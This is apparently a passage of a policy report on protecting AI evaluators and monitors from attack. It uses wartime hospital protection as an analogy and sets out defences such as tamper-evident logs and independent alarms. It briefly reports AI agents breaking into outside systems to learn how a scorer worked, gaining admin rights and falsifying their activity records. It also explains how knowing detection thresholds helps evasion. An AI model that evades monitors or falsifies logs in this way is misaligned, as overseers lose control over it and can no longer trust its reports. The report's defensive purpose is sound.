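Existing rules cover parts of AI oversight. In war, an evaluator's offices and servers are civilian objects, which an army may attack only if they become military objectives. States have recently promised to take these rules more seriously. In November 2026 the ICRC announced practical guidance that more than 160 states had helped to develop. The ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), issued on 7 December on behalf of 133 states, reaffirms that respect for the rules of war should be a political priority. But those rules give AI evaluators no special status and apply only in armed conflict.

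In peacetime, the norm on emergency response teams would not cover METR, a private organisation that does not respond to national emergencies. UN GGE (2015), the source of that norm, also recommended that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. A government could try to bring AI oversight under this second norm by declaring it critical infrastructure, but the protection would still be voluntary. A UN working group reaffirmed the 2015 norms in July 2025. The following month, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but adopted no rule against attacking those who test it. No UN text or intergovernmental declaration from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain such a rule.

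A norm that did so would have to settle at least the following points.

- What it covers. Without some form of official designation, a company could call its whole data centre a safety system. States could register particular evaluators, monitors, logs, shutdown controls and inspection equipment, much as they authorise hospitals. A private evaluator would need a government willing to register it. Guardrails built into commercial products would be difficult to include, because an attacker often cannot disrupt the product without disrupting them too.
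- What it forbids. Disabling a monitor, falsifying its findings and threatening its staff are fairly easy to define. Spying is harder, since states seldom agree to give it up and the 1972 clause itself protected spy satellites. But theft is the most likely attack in peacetime. One compromise would be to forbid stealing access to models without guardrails, which could lead to serious harm, while leaving the theft of reports outside the norm.
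- The duty not to misuse it. A protected evaluator should not gather intelligence for an army, take part in cyberattacks or share its servers with military systems. Accidents need separate treatment. The agents that acted against real people during tests at the UK's AISI did so without the institute intending it. An evaluator that promptly stops such a test and reports it should keep its protection.
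- How protection ends. The accuser should have to give a specific warning and allow time for an independent check. Meanwhile it could cut the evaluator's access to its own systems, which would contain the danger without an attack. Only the misused part should lose protection, and only until the misuse stops.
- Who attributes attacks. The chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW, offers a useful precedent. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The next year the OPCW's members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation do this itself. A panel for AI oversight would need the same freedom from vetoes. States would also have to agree in advance to preserve logs and hand them over, because the evidence could be gone within days.
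- What follows. The OPCW blamed Syria's air force in 2020 for attacks in 2017, and its members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. That was slow and mild. States could agree beforehand that a finding would automatically suspend the culprit's benefits under the agreement, and that the others would help to restore the damaged monitor. If an AI agent carried out the attack on its own initiative, its developer would have to answer for it.

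States would probably find it easiest to agree on a norm against attacking the equipment that verifies an AI treaty. Each side would have inspectors and instruments on the other's territory, so each would have something to lose if the norm broke down.

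## Does it help to mark a protected site or disclose its location?

Telling an army where a hospital is can prevent a mistaken attack, but it also helps an army that wants to attack the hospital find it. Al-Kateab (2022), a doctor who ran a hospital in rebel-held Aleppo, wrote that the more accessible a hospital is, the easier it is to attack.

Disclosure makes a site safer only if the mistaken attacks it prevents outnumber the deliberate attacks it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undisclosed clinic has a 4% chance each year of a mistaken attack and a 2% chance of a deliberate one. If disclosure cuts the risk of a mistaken attack to 1% and raises the risk of a deliberate one to 3%, the total risk falls from 6% to 4%. If it makes the same cut but raises the risk of a deliberate attack to 8%, the total rises to 9%. The result depends on who receives the information and on how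 hard the site would be to find without it.

### How Syria's no-strike list worked

In September 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, began giving the locations of aid sites in Syria to the US-led coalition that was bombing Islamic State. It also gave them to Russia and Turkey after those countries intervened in the war, as the research institute The Century Foundation explained in 2019. The UN called this humanitarian deconfliction, and many people called the result the no-strike list.

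Aid organisations sent OCHA the coordinates of sites on a form, and OCHA forwarded them to military contacts without checking them, according to Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case based on a UN inquiry. OCHA did not send them to rebel groups or directly to the Syrian government, which it expected Russia to inform. It did not start mapping the coordinates and asking the organisations to confirm them until September 2019.

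Joining the list was officially voluntary, but the head of Idlib province's health directorate said many donors would not support a facility that stayed off it. In March 2018 twelve organisations shared the coordinates of 60 facilities, a step that the Syrian American Medical Society's *SAMS and 11 Other Humanitarian Organizations Share Hospital Coordinates* (2018) called a last resort. The organisations did not trust Syria or Russia to obey the law, but they hoped the list would deter attacks because OCHA had promised to monitor and report them.

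### The bombing of listed hospitals

Syrian and Russian forces began an offensive in the rebel-held northwest in late April 2019. By mid-September, the UN human rights office had counted 54 hospitals and clinics attacked in opposition territory. At least seven were on a UN list that gave Russia and other military powers the locations of sites to avoid.

SBS's *12 Hours. Four Syrian hospitals bombed. Evidence reveals one culprit*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation from October 2019, reconstructs the bombing of four listed hospitals within 12 hours on 5 and 6 May. The reporters compared the strike times with logs from volunteers who watch for warplanes and with recordings of Russian air force radio.

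At 2:32 p.m. on 5 May, a Russian ground controller gave a pilot the exact coordinates of Nabad al Hayat, an underground surgical hospital. The pilot reported seeing the target six minutes later, and at 2:40 confirmed releasing the weapons. Local journalists filmed three bombs going through the roof. The staff had left three days earlier after warnings. At Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital, three miles away, a doctor and a pilot each reported four strikes about five minutes apart. That attack killed a man standing outside.

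This is very strong evidence that Russian pilots bombed the hospitals, and the matching coordinates almost rule out the possibility that a stray bomb hit Nabad al Hayat. It does not show where Russia got the coordinates.

A second *Times* investigation that December found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of 182 listed sites since April, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's reprint, *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*. All 27 were hospitals or clinics. The *Times* also examined seven attacks on off-limits health facilities and blamed the Syrian military for at least four, the Russian air force for one and rebels for at least one, as The Hill's *NYT* reported.

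Russia and Syria denied attacking hospitals. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, showed photographs of buildings that were still intact after the alleged strikes and warned that fighters could hide in listed sites, according to TASS's *Russia's UN envoy demonstrates photos to prove Idlib hospitals not damaged*. He also said Russia had received 12 false sets of coordinates in July 2019 alone. Syria's government told the UN that terrorists had overrun every health facility in Idlib, so that none still counted as a hospital.

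The *Times* found that some of Nebenzya's claims were false, but his complaint about coordinates had some basis. One organisation had submitted wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites, and nobody corrected them for eight months. Such errors may also weaken the photographs as evidence, because a picture taken at a wrong location would show an intact building even if bombs had destroyed the real hospital.

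### Did the list help the bombers?

Many Syrian medical workers thought that sharing hospitals' coordinates led to more attacks. The head of Idlib's health directorate said that after they shared coordinates, the bombing increased and became more precise. Mark Lowcock, who ran the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), asked the Security Council why a hospital would share its location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". In June 2019, doctors in Idlib said they would stop sharing coordinates (Hall and Daragahi, 2019, *Doctors in Idlib will no longer share coordinates of hospitals with UN*).

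Years earlier, a UN representative had asked al-Kateab, a doctor, for the coordinates of the last hospital in besieged Aleppo, but would not promise that the UN would blame Russia if bombs then hit it. Al-Kateab refused to share them and believed this was why the hospital survived, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry*.

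One surviving hospital is weak evidence, and others that kept their locations private were hit. In February 2020, strikes damaged two neighbouring hospitals in Daret Izza, west of Aleppo, that had both decided not to share theirs. The manager of a listed hospital says in *To share or not to share?* (Abyad, 2020) that sharing made very little difference, because hospitals are large public buildings and surveillance aircraft were always overhead. According to Doctors Without Borders' *Syrian Doctors Risk It All to Save Lives*, staff at another Syrian hospital never let anyone film it, to keep its location secret, but it was attacked too.

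Errors in the list provide a better test of whether attackers used it to find their targets. When bombs hit one hospital in May 2019, its listed coordinates pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres away, so whoever bombed the hospital had found it some other way.

The overall counts cannot show whether listing a hospital protects it, because they do not include the share of the area's hospitals that were on the list. By one monitoring group's count, six of the 24 facilities attacked in the offensive's first four weeks were listed. Chance would produce that result if a quarter of the area's hospitals were listed, but if only a tenth were, listing would look dangerous.

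The list probably made little difference to large hospitals that everyone could see. It may have endangered hidden ones, such as Nabad al Hayat, which had recently moved to an underground site on farmland for safety. It plainly failed to deter attacks. Its one clear success was making it much harder for Russia to say it had not known a building was a hospital.

### The UN inquiry and its critics

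In July 2019, ten members of the Security Council formally asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to investigate. He appointed a three-member Board of Inquiry to examine seven incidents. The board examined six, because the seventh site was neither on the list nor supported by the UN. Syria did not answer the board's requests to visit, so the board relied on witness accounts, satellite images and other records. It had no mandate to make legal findings, as UN News (2020) noted.

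The full report of 185 pages is confidential. Guterres published a summary in April 2020 with these findings.

| Site | Date in 2019 | Probably responsible | Board's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| School in Madiq Castle | 28 April | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |
| Rakaya health centre | 3 May | Syrian government | Highly probable |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | 7 May | Syrian government and its allies | Plausible |
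| Nayrab refugee camp | 14 May | Armed opposition groups or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham | Probable |
| Kafr Nobol (Kafr Nabl) hospital | 4 July | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |
| Ariha child protection centre | 28 July | Syrian government and/or its allies | Highly probable |

The summary never named Russia as a culprit. *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* reports that Human Rights Watch called this "deeply disappointing" and that only four states gave the board information. The board was right to grade its findings cautiously on such evidence. But Britain's UN ambassador had told the Security Council that only Russia and Syria flew aircraft in the area, so readers were left to infer that "its allies" in the summary meant Russia.

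The choice of incidents also spared Russia scrutiny. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem* (2020) notes that Russian aircraft had hit the Kafr Nobol hospital in May and November, while the board studied a July attack that the centre attributes to Syria alone. It also criticizes the board for making more than a dozen recommendations to OCHA and none on holding the attackers accountable.

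The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre thought the board had been too lenient with the UN. The board recommended sending coordinates directly to the Syrian government unless an organisation objected, but the centre replied that giving the suspected bomber more information was hardly a solution.

That objection is convincing for hospitals in Idlib but not for the Nayrab camp, where shelling killed 11 people. OCHA had sent the camp's location to the US-led coalition and Turkey, but the board found no sign that the opposition groups that probably fired had received it. If they never received it, it could not have restrained them, though telling them might not have helped either, since a pro-government militia was based in the camp.

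### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Telling an army where aid workers will be can fail to protect them even when the army has agreed to cooperate. On 1 April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven people working for the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The charity had cleared the delivery with Israel's military and given it the planned route, details of the vehicles and photographs of the staff.

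DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), from Australia's foreign ministry, describes how the details in the notice reached the military's regional command but not the brigade that carried out the strikes or its drone operators. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the operators could not see it at night. They saw a guard on an aid truck fire into the air, and brigade staff concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy.

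The brigade asked the military's liaison office about the gunmen. The office contacted the charity's US headquarters, which messaged a worker in Gaza. This exchange apparently continued after the strikes had begun. Higher command had refused to allow a strike beside the aid warehouse, but brigade officers decided that the cars became legitimate targets once they drove away. They hit three cars in four minutes, as survivors of each of the first two strikes moved to the next car.

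The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) called the attack a grave mistake and a serious violation of procedures. The IDF dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three commanders. In August 2026 its prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation, finding no "reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct".

*Israel slammed for closing probe* (Chatelle, 2026) reports that Britain, Canada and Australia called the decision to close the probe "shameful", and that Poland summoned Israel's ambassador. World Central Kitchen said the military could not credibly investigate itself and asked for an independent inquiry. The military has also changed its account. In 2026 it said the charity had not coordinated the route, and gave this as one reason its officers suspected a hijacking. In 2024 the head of its inquiry had told the Australian adviser that investigators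 discovered the change of route only later, so it played no part.

Prosecutors did order a criminal investigation into a different failure of coordination (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026, *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings*). In January 2024, two paramedics died in Gaza City when a shell allegedly hit their ambulance, although the military had been coordinating its journey.

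### A red cross for computers

Hackers see only addresses on a network, so a red cross on a roof doesn't show them that the computers inside are protected. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark for the computers of medical services and Red Cross organisations. Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published one design in 2023.

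1. A government or other recognised authority confirms, with a digital signature, that an organisation may use the emblem.
2. The organisation attaches a signed emblem to its servers or internet addresses.
3. Anyone planning an attack can look for the emblem and check the signatures. The check resembles ordinary traffic, because attackers would not look if doing so gave them away.

Linker and Basin used proof software to verify that, under stated assumptions, outsiders cannot forge the emblem. The proof does not show whether attackers would respect the emblem.

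Some attackers might respect a mark. In 2020 a ransomware gang disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, with a ransom note addressed to the university. When police told the gang it had hit a hospital, it handed over the decryption key. Malware can evidently check for a mark when its makers have a reason to care. Several gangs have written malware that checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian, presumably to avoid trouble with the police at home.

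The digital emblem is not ready for general use. In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue developing it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken up digital emblems in a working group. It does not appear to have published a finished standard by late 2026, and states would still have to recognise the emblem in law.

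The ICRC acknowledges two main risks. An attacker could search the internet for emblems to compile a list of hospitals, many with weak security. An army could also put the emblem on a military server. A signature identifies who vouched for the server, which helps assign blame afterwards, but cannot show what the server is doing.

### When does disclosure help?

Disclosure helps when the other side wants to avoid the site. In Yemen, OCHA had given a Saudi-led coalition some 64,000 locations by late 2018, compared with 778 in Syria. Lowcock said the system had largely spared the aid operation from accidental harm, though he was judging OCHA's own work and the coalition was still accused of bombing hospitals. Even so, aid workers in Yemen thought the list was worth having.

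Disclosing a site's location can also help against a hostile party if someone will identify who attacked it and punish them. Jan Egeland, a former UN adviser on Syria, said such lists can work if attackers know "there will be consequences if they don't check the list". In Syria, Russia could veto Security Council action, and the UN would not even promise al-Kateab that it would name the culprit.

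Marking a site or disclosing its location can help only if the information is accurate and reaches whoever decides to fire, in a form they can use at that moment. The US military had the coordinates of the hospital in Kunduz when one of its gunships attacked the building.

### What should AI overseers keep secret?

An AI monitor is easier to hide than a hospital, because no patients have to find it. But regulators and the public have no reason to trust a monitor they know nothing about. It is therefore sensible to disclose some types of information about the monitor and keep others secret.

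| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| That the oversight exists, who runs it and who pays for it | Everyone |
| Test results and past failures | Everyone, after a delay if publication would expose an unrepaired flaw |
| Locations of monitoring servers and backup logs | The operator and an independent auditor |
| Names of staff who hold passwords or access to unreleased models | Their employer and the auditor |
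| Exact detection rules and alarm thresholds | The operator and the auditor |

Publishing the first two kinds of information gives an attacker little practical help. It may show which evaluator is worth attacking, but a well-known evaluator cannot hide that. Publishing the other three would help an attacker directly. For example, someone who knows that an alarm sounds after ten suspicious requests can stop at nine.

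The AI agent being monitored may itself look for the monitor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how a scorer worked, and a label reading "monitor" could help such an agent find the system it wants to evade. The label could also keep an agent that is trying to follow its instructions from shutting the monitor down by accident. It is therefore safest to label systems that an agent can recognise but has no permission to change.

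In a war, a government might tell an enemy that a building houses the monitor for a dangerous AI system. This makes sense if the enemy also fears losing control of AI. It would be reckless if the enemy wants to cause chaos. It would also be reckless if the building runs military software as well, because the enemy might see the notice as an attempt to shield that software.

Secrecy reduces accountability. A company can describe a weak monitor as robust if no outsider can see its rules. Users whose requests it wrongly blocks cannot challenge a rule they have not read, and the public cannot check anonymous evaluators for conflicts of interest. The UN inquiry on Syria had this problem too, because readers of the summary cannot examine the evidence for its judgment of "highly probable".

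When detection rules are secret, an independent auditor can restore some outside scrutiny by inspecting them and publishing a judgement. The auditor should inspect them on the operator's premises where possible, to avoid creating another copy that someone could steal. Operators could also publish old rules once they no longer reveal anything about the current ones.

Companies will be tempted to keep too much secret, because secrecy also hides embarrassing facts. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A tamper-evident log can meet that standard, so its operator has little security reason to hide the design. Detection rules usually need to stay secret, because someone who knows a rule can often get around it.

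## How can an oversight system be built to survive an attack?

An attack does less harm if the service it hits keeps working or recovers quickly. Nobody stopped the bombing of Syria's hospitals, so health workers spent years moving them underground, splitting them into smaller sites and keeping spare ones ready. Elsewhere, aid organisations have put more effort into winning the trust of local people. AI developers and evaluators can borrow some of these ideas, but they also need measures from computer security.

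### Moving hospitals underground

Syrian medics moved patients into basements as air attacks increased. *Saving Lives Underground* (Fallon and Kieval, 2017) describes three designs that developed from this practice. Fallon and Kieval wrote for campaigners and Syrian medical groups who wanted donors to fund more underground hospitals, so they had a reason to emphasise the successes.

| Design | Average cost | Main drawback |
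|---|---|---|
| Basement of an existing building, with empty floors above to absorb bombs | $80,000–175,000, or up to $1 million for a large hospital | Least protection |
| Cave in a mountainside | $200,000–800,000 | Needs a mountain |
| New building several metres below ground | $800,000–1.5 million | Highest cost and longest construction time |

The M10 hospital in Aleppo used the basement design. Over six months in 2014, its staff dug tunnels between basements, emptied the three floors above and added sandbags and thick walls. They moved the staff dormitories underground first. Bombs hit M10 22 times in less than four years, and nobody died inside after the work was complete. But in October 2016 a bomb just outside the entrance killed three maintenance workers. The hospital closed that month because attacks came faster than staff could repair the damage.

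The Central Cave Hospital, in Hama province, lies under more than 20 metres of rock. Fallon and Kieval counted three direct hits by spring 2017, with no deaths inside. *Understanding and Preventing Attacks on Health Facilities During Armed Conflict in Syria* (Omar, 2020) reports 11, possibly because it covers a longer period. A missile killed the hospital's co-founder, Hasan al-Araj, in an ambulance as he left the building, and neither count includes his death.

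Fallon and Kieval also write that no health worker had died from an attack while working in a fully underground hospital. They seem to mean only deaths from explosions, because they describe a surgeon, Ali Darwish, who died in March 2017 after bombs released a chemical at the entrance of an underground hospital in Latamnah. Chemical gas is heavier than air, so it sinks into the places where people shelter from bombs. The attackers had also begun using bunker-busting bombs, which penetrate the ground before they explode. An aid director said, "The regime is changing their strategy according to our strategy." Fortification made the hospitals harder to destroy but did not deter a government that could switch to other weapons.

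Building hospitals underground may still have been good value. One strike on an above-ground hospital in Idlib in April 2017 did damage that would cost about $650,000 to repair, so repairing the damage from three such strikes would cost more than building the most expensive underground hospital. This comparison leaves out repairs to the underground hospitals, which bombs also damaged.

Ukraine is now building underground too. ABC News' *Ukraine's schools, hospitals are going underground amid escalating Russian attacks* (2026) describes plans for a medical facility in the Kharkiv region for up to 2,000 patients. Another underground hospital, near the front, will cover 600 square metres and cost €2.5 million, according to the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. Protect Ukraine's *Donate for underground hospital Ukraine* reports that the charity behind it had raised €750,000 by August 2026.

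### Smaller, spare and mobile sites

*The cascading impacts of attacks on health in Syria* (Haar, Rayes and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 health workers who had experienced attacks in northern Syria. One physician said they had built more, smaller sites because a single bomb could destroy an expensive hospital. Managers also put different services in separate buildings. This kept some care available after a strike but made a patient's treatment harder to coordinate. Sites outside towns were safer but harder to reach. A nurse who felt very safe in an underground hospital said the road to it was dangerous.

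Some clinics relied on hiding. *Stifling stateness*, a study of how the Syrian government attacked rebel administration, describes a maternity hospital that opened in 2016 in an abandoned office building on a residential street, where it would attract less attention.

In Douma, near Damascus, the British government paid to fit out a spare underground hospital beside one that was already working. A tunnel connected them so that patients and staff could move during an attack. IMPACT Initiatives' *HMG independent monitoring programme* (2017) confirmed after eight visits that workers had finished the spare hospital, with 17 rooms, ventilation and two emergency exits. But the plans called for a tunnel only 50 metres long, so the spare could replace a bombed building but could not help once Syrian government forces captured the town in April 2018.

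Health agencies can also spread out their supplies. When fighting closed more than 70 health facilities in northwest Syria in early 2020, WHO had two months' worth of essential medicines stored on both sides of the Turkish border, according to *Public health round-up* (2020). WHO also added mobile clinics that could follow people as they fled. *Managing health systems under armed conflict*, a review of several wars, lists mobile medical points in Gaza and decentralised resources in Sudan. Countries reported using these measures, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they worked.

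The evidence is better on how long services take to recover. *Quantifying the effects of attacks on health facilities on health service use* (Burbach, Tappis and colleagues, 2024) covers 69 attacks on 18 facilities in northwest Syria. Allowing for other fighting nearby, outpatient visits fell by 51% the day after an attack and stayed below normal for 37 days. After air strikes, the reduction lasted 116 days. Basic clinics lost 75% of their outpatient visits the next day, compared with 46% at hospitals. Splitting services among small sites limits what one bomb can destroy, but each site may lose more of its work when attacked. The study did not compare fortified sites with ordinary ones.

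### Winning local acceptance

Aid organisations also try to make people want them to stay. *From Insecurity to Health Service Delivery* describes how organisations in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo discuss their programmes with local people and have codes of conduct on fraud and sexual abuse. One aid worker said their organisation signed a protocol for each commitment it made, and had the codes of conduct because a scandal could cause trouble later.

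Local support can help a clinic recover. *Healthcare under fire* credits the staff and community of the Irabanda Health Post, in the Central African Republic, with keeping all its services except vaccination going despite murder and pillage. It is less clear that such support prevents attacks. *A baseline review of the current use of armed escorts* cites a comparison of aid groups in Angola, Sierra Leone and Ecuador, in which closer integration into communities did not reliably make the groups safer.

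An AI evaluator needs acceptance from the developers that give it access. It can earn this by keeping their secrets and admitting its own mistakes. But if it has to produce favourable results to keep that acceptance, it loses the independence that made it useful.

### Separating the monitor from the AI system

A monitor should run on different machines from the AI system it watches, and under different accounts. An agent that takes control of its own machine would still have to break into another one to reach the monitor. The monitor's software should also come from somewhere the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over an internal system that supplied them with software. If a monitor had got its software from the same system, the agents might have been able to change that software too.

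Overseers who work away from the AI system rely on a network connection to it. Ditz and colleagues point out that an attacker can stop them from intervening by targeting only their network. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a second connection through a different supplier.

Developers may also believe that a system is isolated when it isn't. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the models reached the internet because of a configuration error in a test environment run by another company. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds such environments, describes a test that used a fictional company name that turned out to match a real internet domain. Test designers should use domain endings such as ".example"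 and ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Someone should also try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each test.

### Fewer privileges and short-lived credentials

If a monitor only needs to read an agent's activity, its account should not be able to change anything. Someone who stole the account's password could then spy on the agent but not give it orders or edit its records. Limits on access helped the evaluator METR in March 2026, because the key stolen from it worked only for public models.

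Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from a stolen copy, but they are much less useful when an intruder still has access to the machine that stores them. If METR's key had expired after a day, a thief who had only copied it could have used it for only about a day instead of three weeks. But METR found that this thief had also arranged lasting access to the server where the key was stored, and so could probably have collected each replacement.

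Tight limits also slow people down. METR keeps its strictest controls for unreleased models and companies' secrets, so that researchers can work more freely with public models. This is sensible for an organisation that runs many experiments, but it depends on people sorting data correctly. They sometimes made mistakes, which is how sensitive results got into the database that METR exposed in May.

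### An independent route for alarms

An intruder who controls the system carrying a monitor's alarms can suppress them. Serious alarms should have another route to the people on duty, such as a separate network and an automatic phone call. In Syria, spotters with walkie-talkies warned hospitals about approaching warplanes. Staff at the Central Cave Hospital also trained their dog to bark and run inside when it heard one.

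A monitor can also send a regular signal to show that it is working, with an alarm if the signal stops. This detects a monitor that someone has switched off, but not one altered to report that all is well. To detect an altered monitor, the operator can plant harmless test events that it should catch. An intruder who can recognise the test events could let the monitor catch only those, so they need to resemble real misbehaviour and arrive at unpredictable times.

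An oversight system needs someone to receive its alarms and take them seriously. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute acted within an hour of the alarm about their misbehaving agents. The alarm would have helped much less if they had been in the habit of ignoring alarms.

### Fixed and verified software

Many organisations let their computers install the newest version of a program automatically, so an attacker who publishes a malicious version reaches them at once. They can instead choose one version, check it, and record its fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a good method nobody can make a different file with the same one.

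A version number alone doesn't guarantee that code is unchanged. The hackers who took over the Trivy security scanner also replaced older versions of one component, so users who requested one of those versions by number could still receive malicious code. The malicious code's fingerprint would not have matched the original's. PyPI, the public library of Python software, therefore advises developers to record fingerprints as well as version numbers.

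PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which means refusing any version published within, say, the last three days. It removed the malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway after about two and a half hours, so a three-day cooldown would have protected everyone who used one. Urgent security fixes would also arrive three days late, though some update tools exempt them by default.

A matching fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but not that the file was safe to begin with. Fingerprints are also of little use when the monitor is an AI model that another company runs over the internet, because the customer never has the file. The customer can only give the model the same test cases each week and look for changes in its answers.

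### Protecting staff

Software controls do little for a reviewer who is being threatened. Ditz and colleagues recommend that staff practise recognising false messages and responding to pressure, and that they disclose conflicts of interest. They also recommend a clear procedure for reporting threats and secure channels for whistleblowers. At least one of these channels should bypass the reviewer's managers, because a manager may be applying the pressure.

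If two people must approve a dangerous action, an attacker has to corrupt or deceive both. Rotating staff between systems makes it harder to know whom to target and gives each new reviewer a chance to notice a predecessor's odd decisions. But a small evaluator may have only two or three people who understand a particular test, and rotation gives more people access to secrets.

Health workers in northern Syria staggered their shifts so that an attack would harm fewer of them. An evaluator can similarly make sure that losing any one person to illness, arrest or a better job would not stop an investigation or leave an alarm unanswered.

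Ditz and colleagues call their list of protections a minimum and say researchers still need to evaluate how well common security measures work for human oversight.

### How a tamper-evident log works

An intruder or an AI agent may try to change the record of what it did. For example, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity records. A tamper-evident log uses cryptographic fingerprints to expose such changes.

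1. The logging system writes the first entry, such as "10:02, agent opened the customer file", and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It writes the second entry, "10:03, agent deleted the customer file", and includes the first entry's fingerprint in it. It then calculates a fingerprint of the whole second entry.
3. It continues in the same way, so each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.
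4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, which stores it with the time.
5. An auditor who wants to check the log recalculates all the fingerprints from the beginning and compares the result with the one the outside party holds.

In symbols, the fingerprint of entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the method of calculation and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint.

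If the agent changes "deleted" to "read" in the second entry, that entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the third. The agent could recalculate every later fingerprint to make the log consistent again, but the last one would then differ from the outside party's copy. Without that copy, an intruder with full control of the log could rewrite all of it undetected.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records like this in 1991, and a company that used their work later printed its fingerprints in the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter them. The outside party can do its job without reading the log, and nobody can work out the entries from the fingerprint. Publishing the entries themselves can be risky. METR suspects that the thief in March may have found the exposed server through public logs of new website certificates, which use a similar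 technique.

A tamper-evident log has several limits.

- It does not make a false entry true. If an agent writes that it ran a safety test when it did not, the log will faithfully preserve the lie. A separate system should therefore record what the agent does, instead of relying on the agent's own account.
- It cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.
- It leaves recent entries exposed. If the system sends a fingerprint every hour, an intruder may be able to rewrite up to an hour of activity before the next one goes out.
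- It shows that someone has changed or deleted an entry but cannot restore the original.

Restoring the original log requires a full copy outside the organisation, on a system that accepts new entries but does not let the sender delete old ones. That copy may contain users' data and companies' secrets, so it needs to be encrypted, and someone other than the log's operator should control who can delete it.

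### Why a fourth monitor helps so little

Suppose a developer has three monitors, and an attacker has a 10% chance of disabling each one. If the three chances are independent, the chance of losing all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose all three use the same administrator account, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker takes it over and shuts them all down. In the other 95% of cases, the attacker still has to disable them one by one. The chance of losing all three becomes

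0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about 51 times as high. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. The table compares two ways to improve the system.

| Monitors | Chance of a shared failure | Chance of losing every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.0510 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.0501 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.0110 |

Adding a fourth monitor reduces the risk by less than 2%, while cutting the chance of a shared failure from 5% to 1% reduces it by nearly four-fifths. A second monitor is still well worth having, because with only one the risk would be about 14.5%. Once it has two or three monitors, the developer should spend its money on removing what could make them fail together.

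The shared part might be an account, a cloud supplier, a software package or one employee with all the passwords. It might also be the AI model that all the monitors run on, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others. The developer can look for such dependencies by switching off one component at a time in a test and seeing which monitors stop. That would miss a weakness that several monitors share, so the developer should also check whether an attack that gets past one monitor gets past the rest.

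Even one in a thousand is probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack. Equipment faults can be nearly independent, but an attacker who has beaten one monitor has learned something that may help with the next. Every extra monitor also adds false alarms and another set of keys to steal.

### What METR changed

METR's response to its two security incidents in 2026 is an example of these measures at a small organisation. METR had made or begun the changes below by 30 July 2026.

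- Its public websites and applications now run in an isolated environment, so a mistake in one of them should not expose internal data. This deals directly with the fault in May. It would not help if someone again put sensitive results into a public database.
- It logs more, including database queries and the use of its API keys, and watches for unusual use of keys, which might have revealed the March theft sooner.
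- It has worked to remove false alarms and has added spending alerts to keys where it can.
- It has shut down old systems that it no longer needed. Each had given attackers another possible way in.
- Credentials now expire sooner, and many accounts can do less.
- Researchers must go through a security review before they put an application on the public internet.
- It has hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. An outside firm, Calif, does more work for it, including simulated attacks.

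These measures are mostly standard practice, and they match the failures well. An attacker who repeated the March theft would probably get much less out of it. But METR has not published any test results, so outsiders cannot tell how well the new measures work. The list also includes little to counter bribery, threats or attempts to discredit the organisation, which would need different defences. Calif both helps METR improve its security and looks for weaknesses in it, so a second firm might notice something Calif had missed.

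METR already held a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential for companies that handle other people's data. For a Type I report, an auditor examines whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also examines whether they worked over a period of months. Developers that share unreleased models should ask for a Type II report.

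### What guidance exists?

Most published guidance is for companies that build or use AI. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA, with partners from many other countries, published guidelines for developing AI systems securely. The guidelines cover a system's whole life, from design to maintenance, including how to protect the supply chain and prepare for incidents.

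A 2024 RAND study led by Sella Nevo is more specific about theft. It defines five levels of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The levels range from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states. The study advises companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them.

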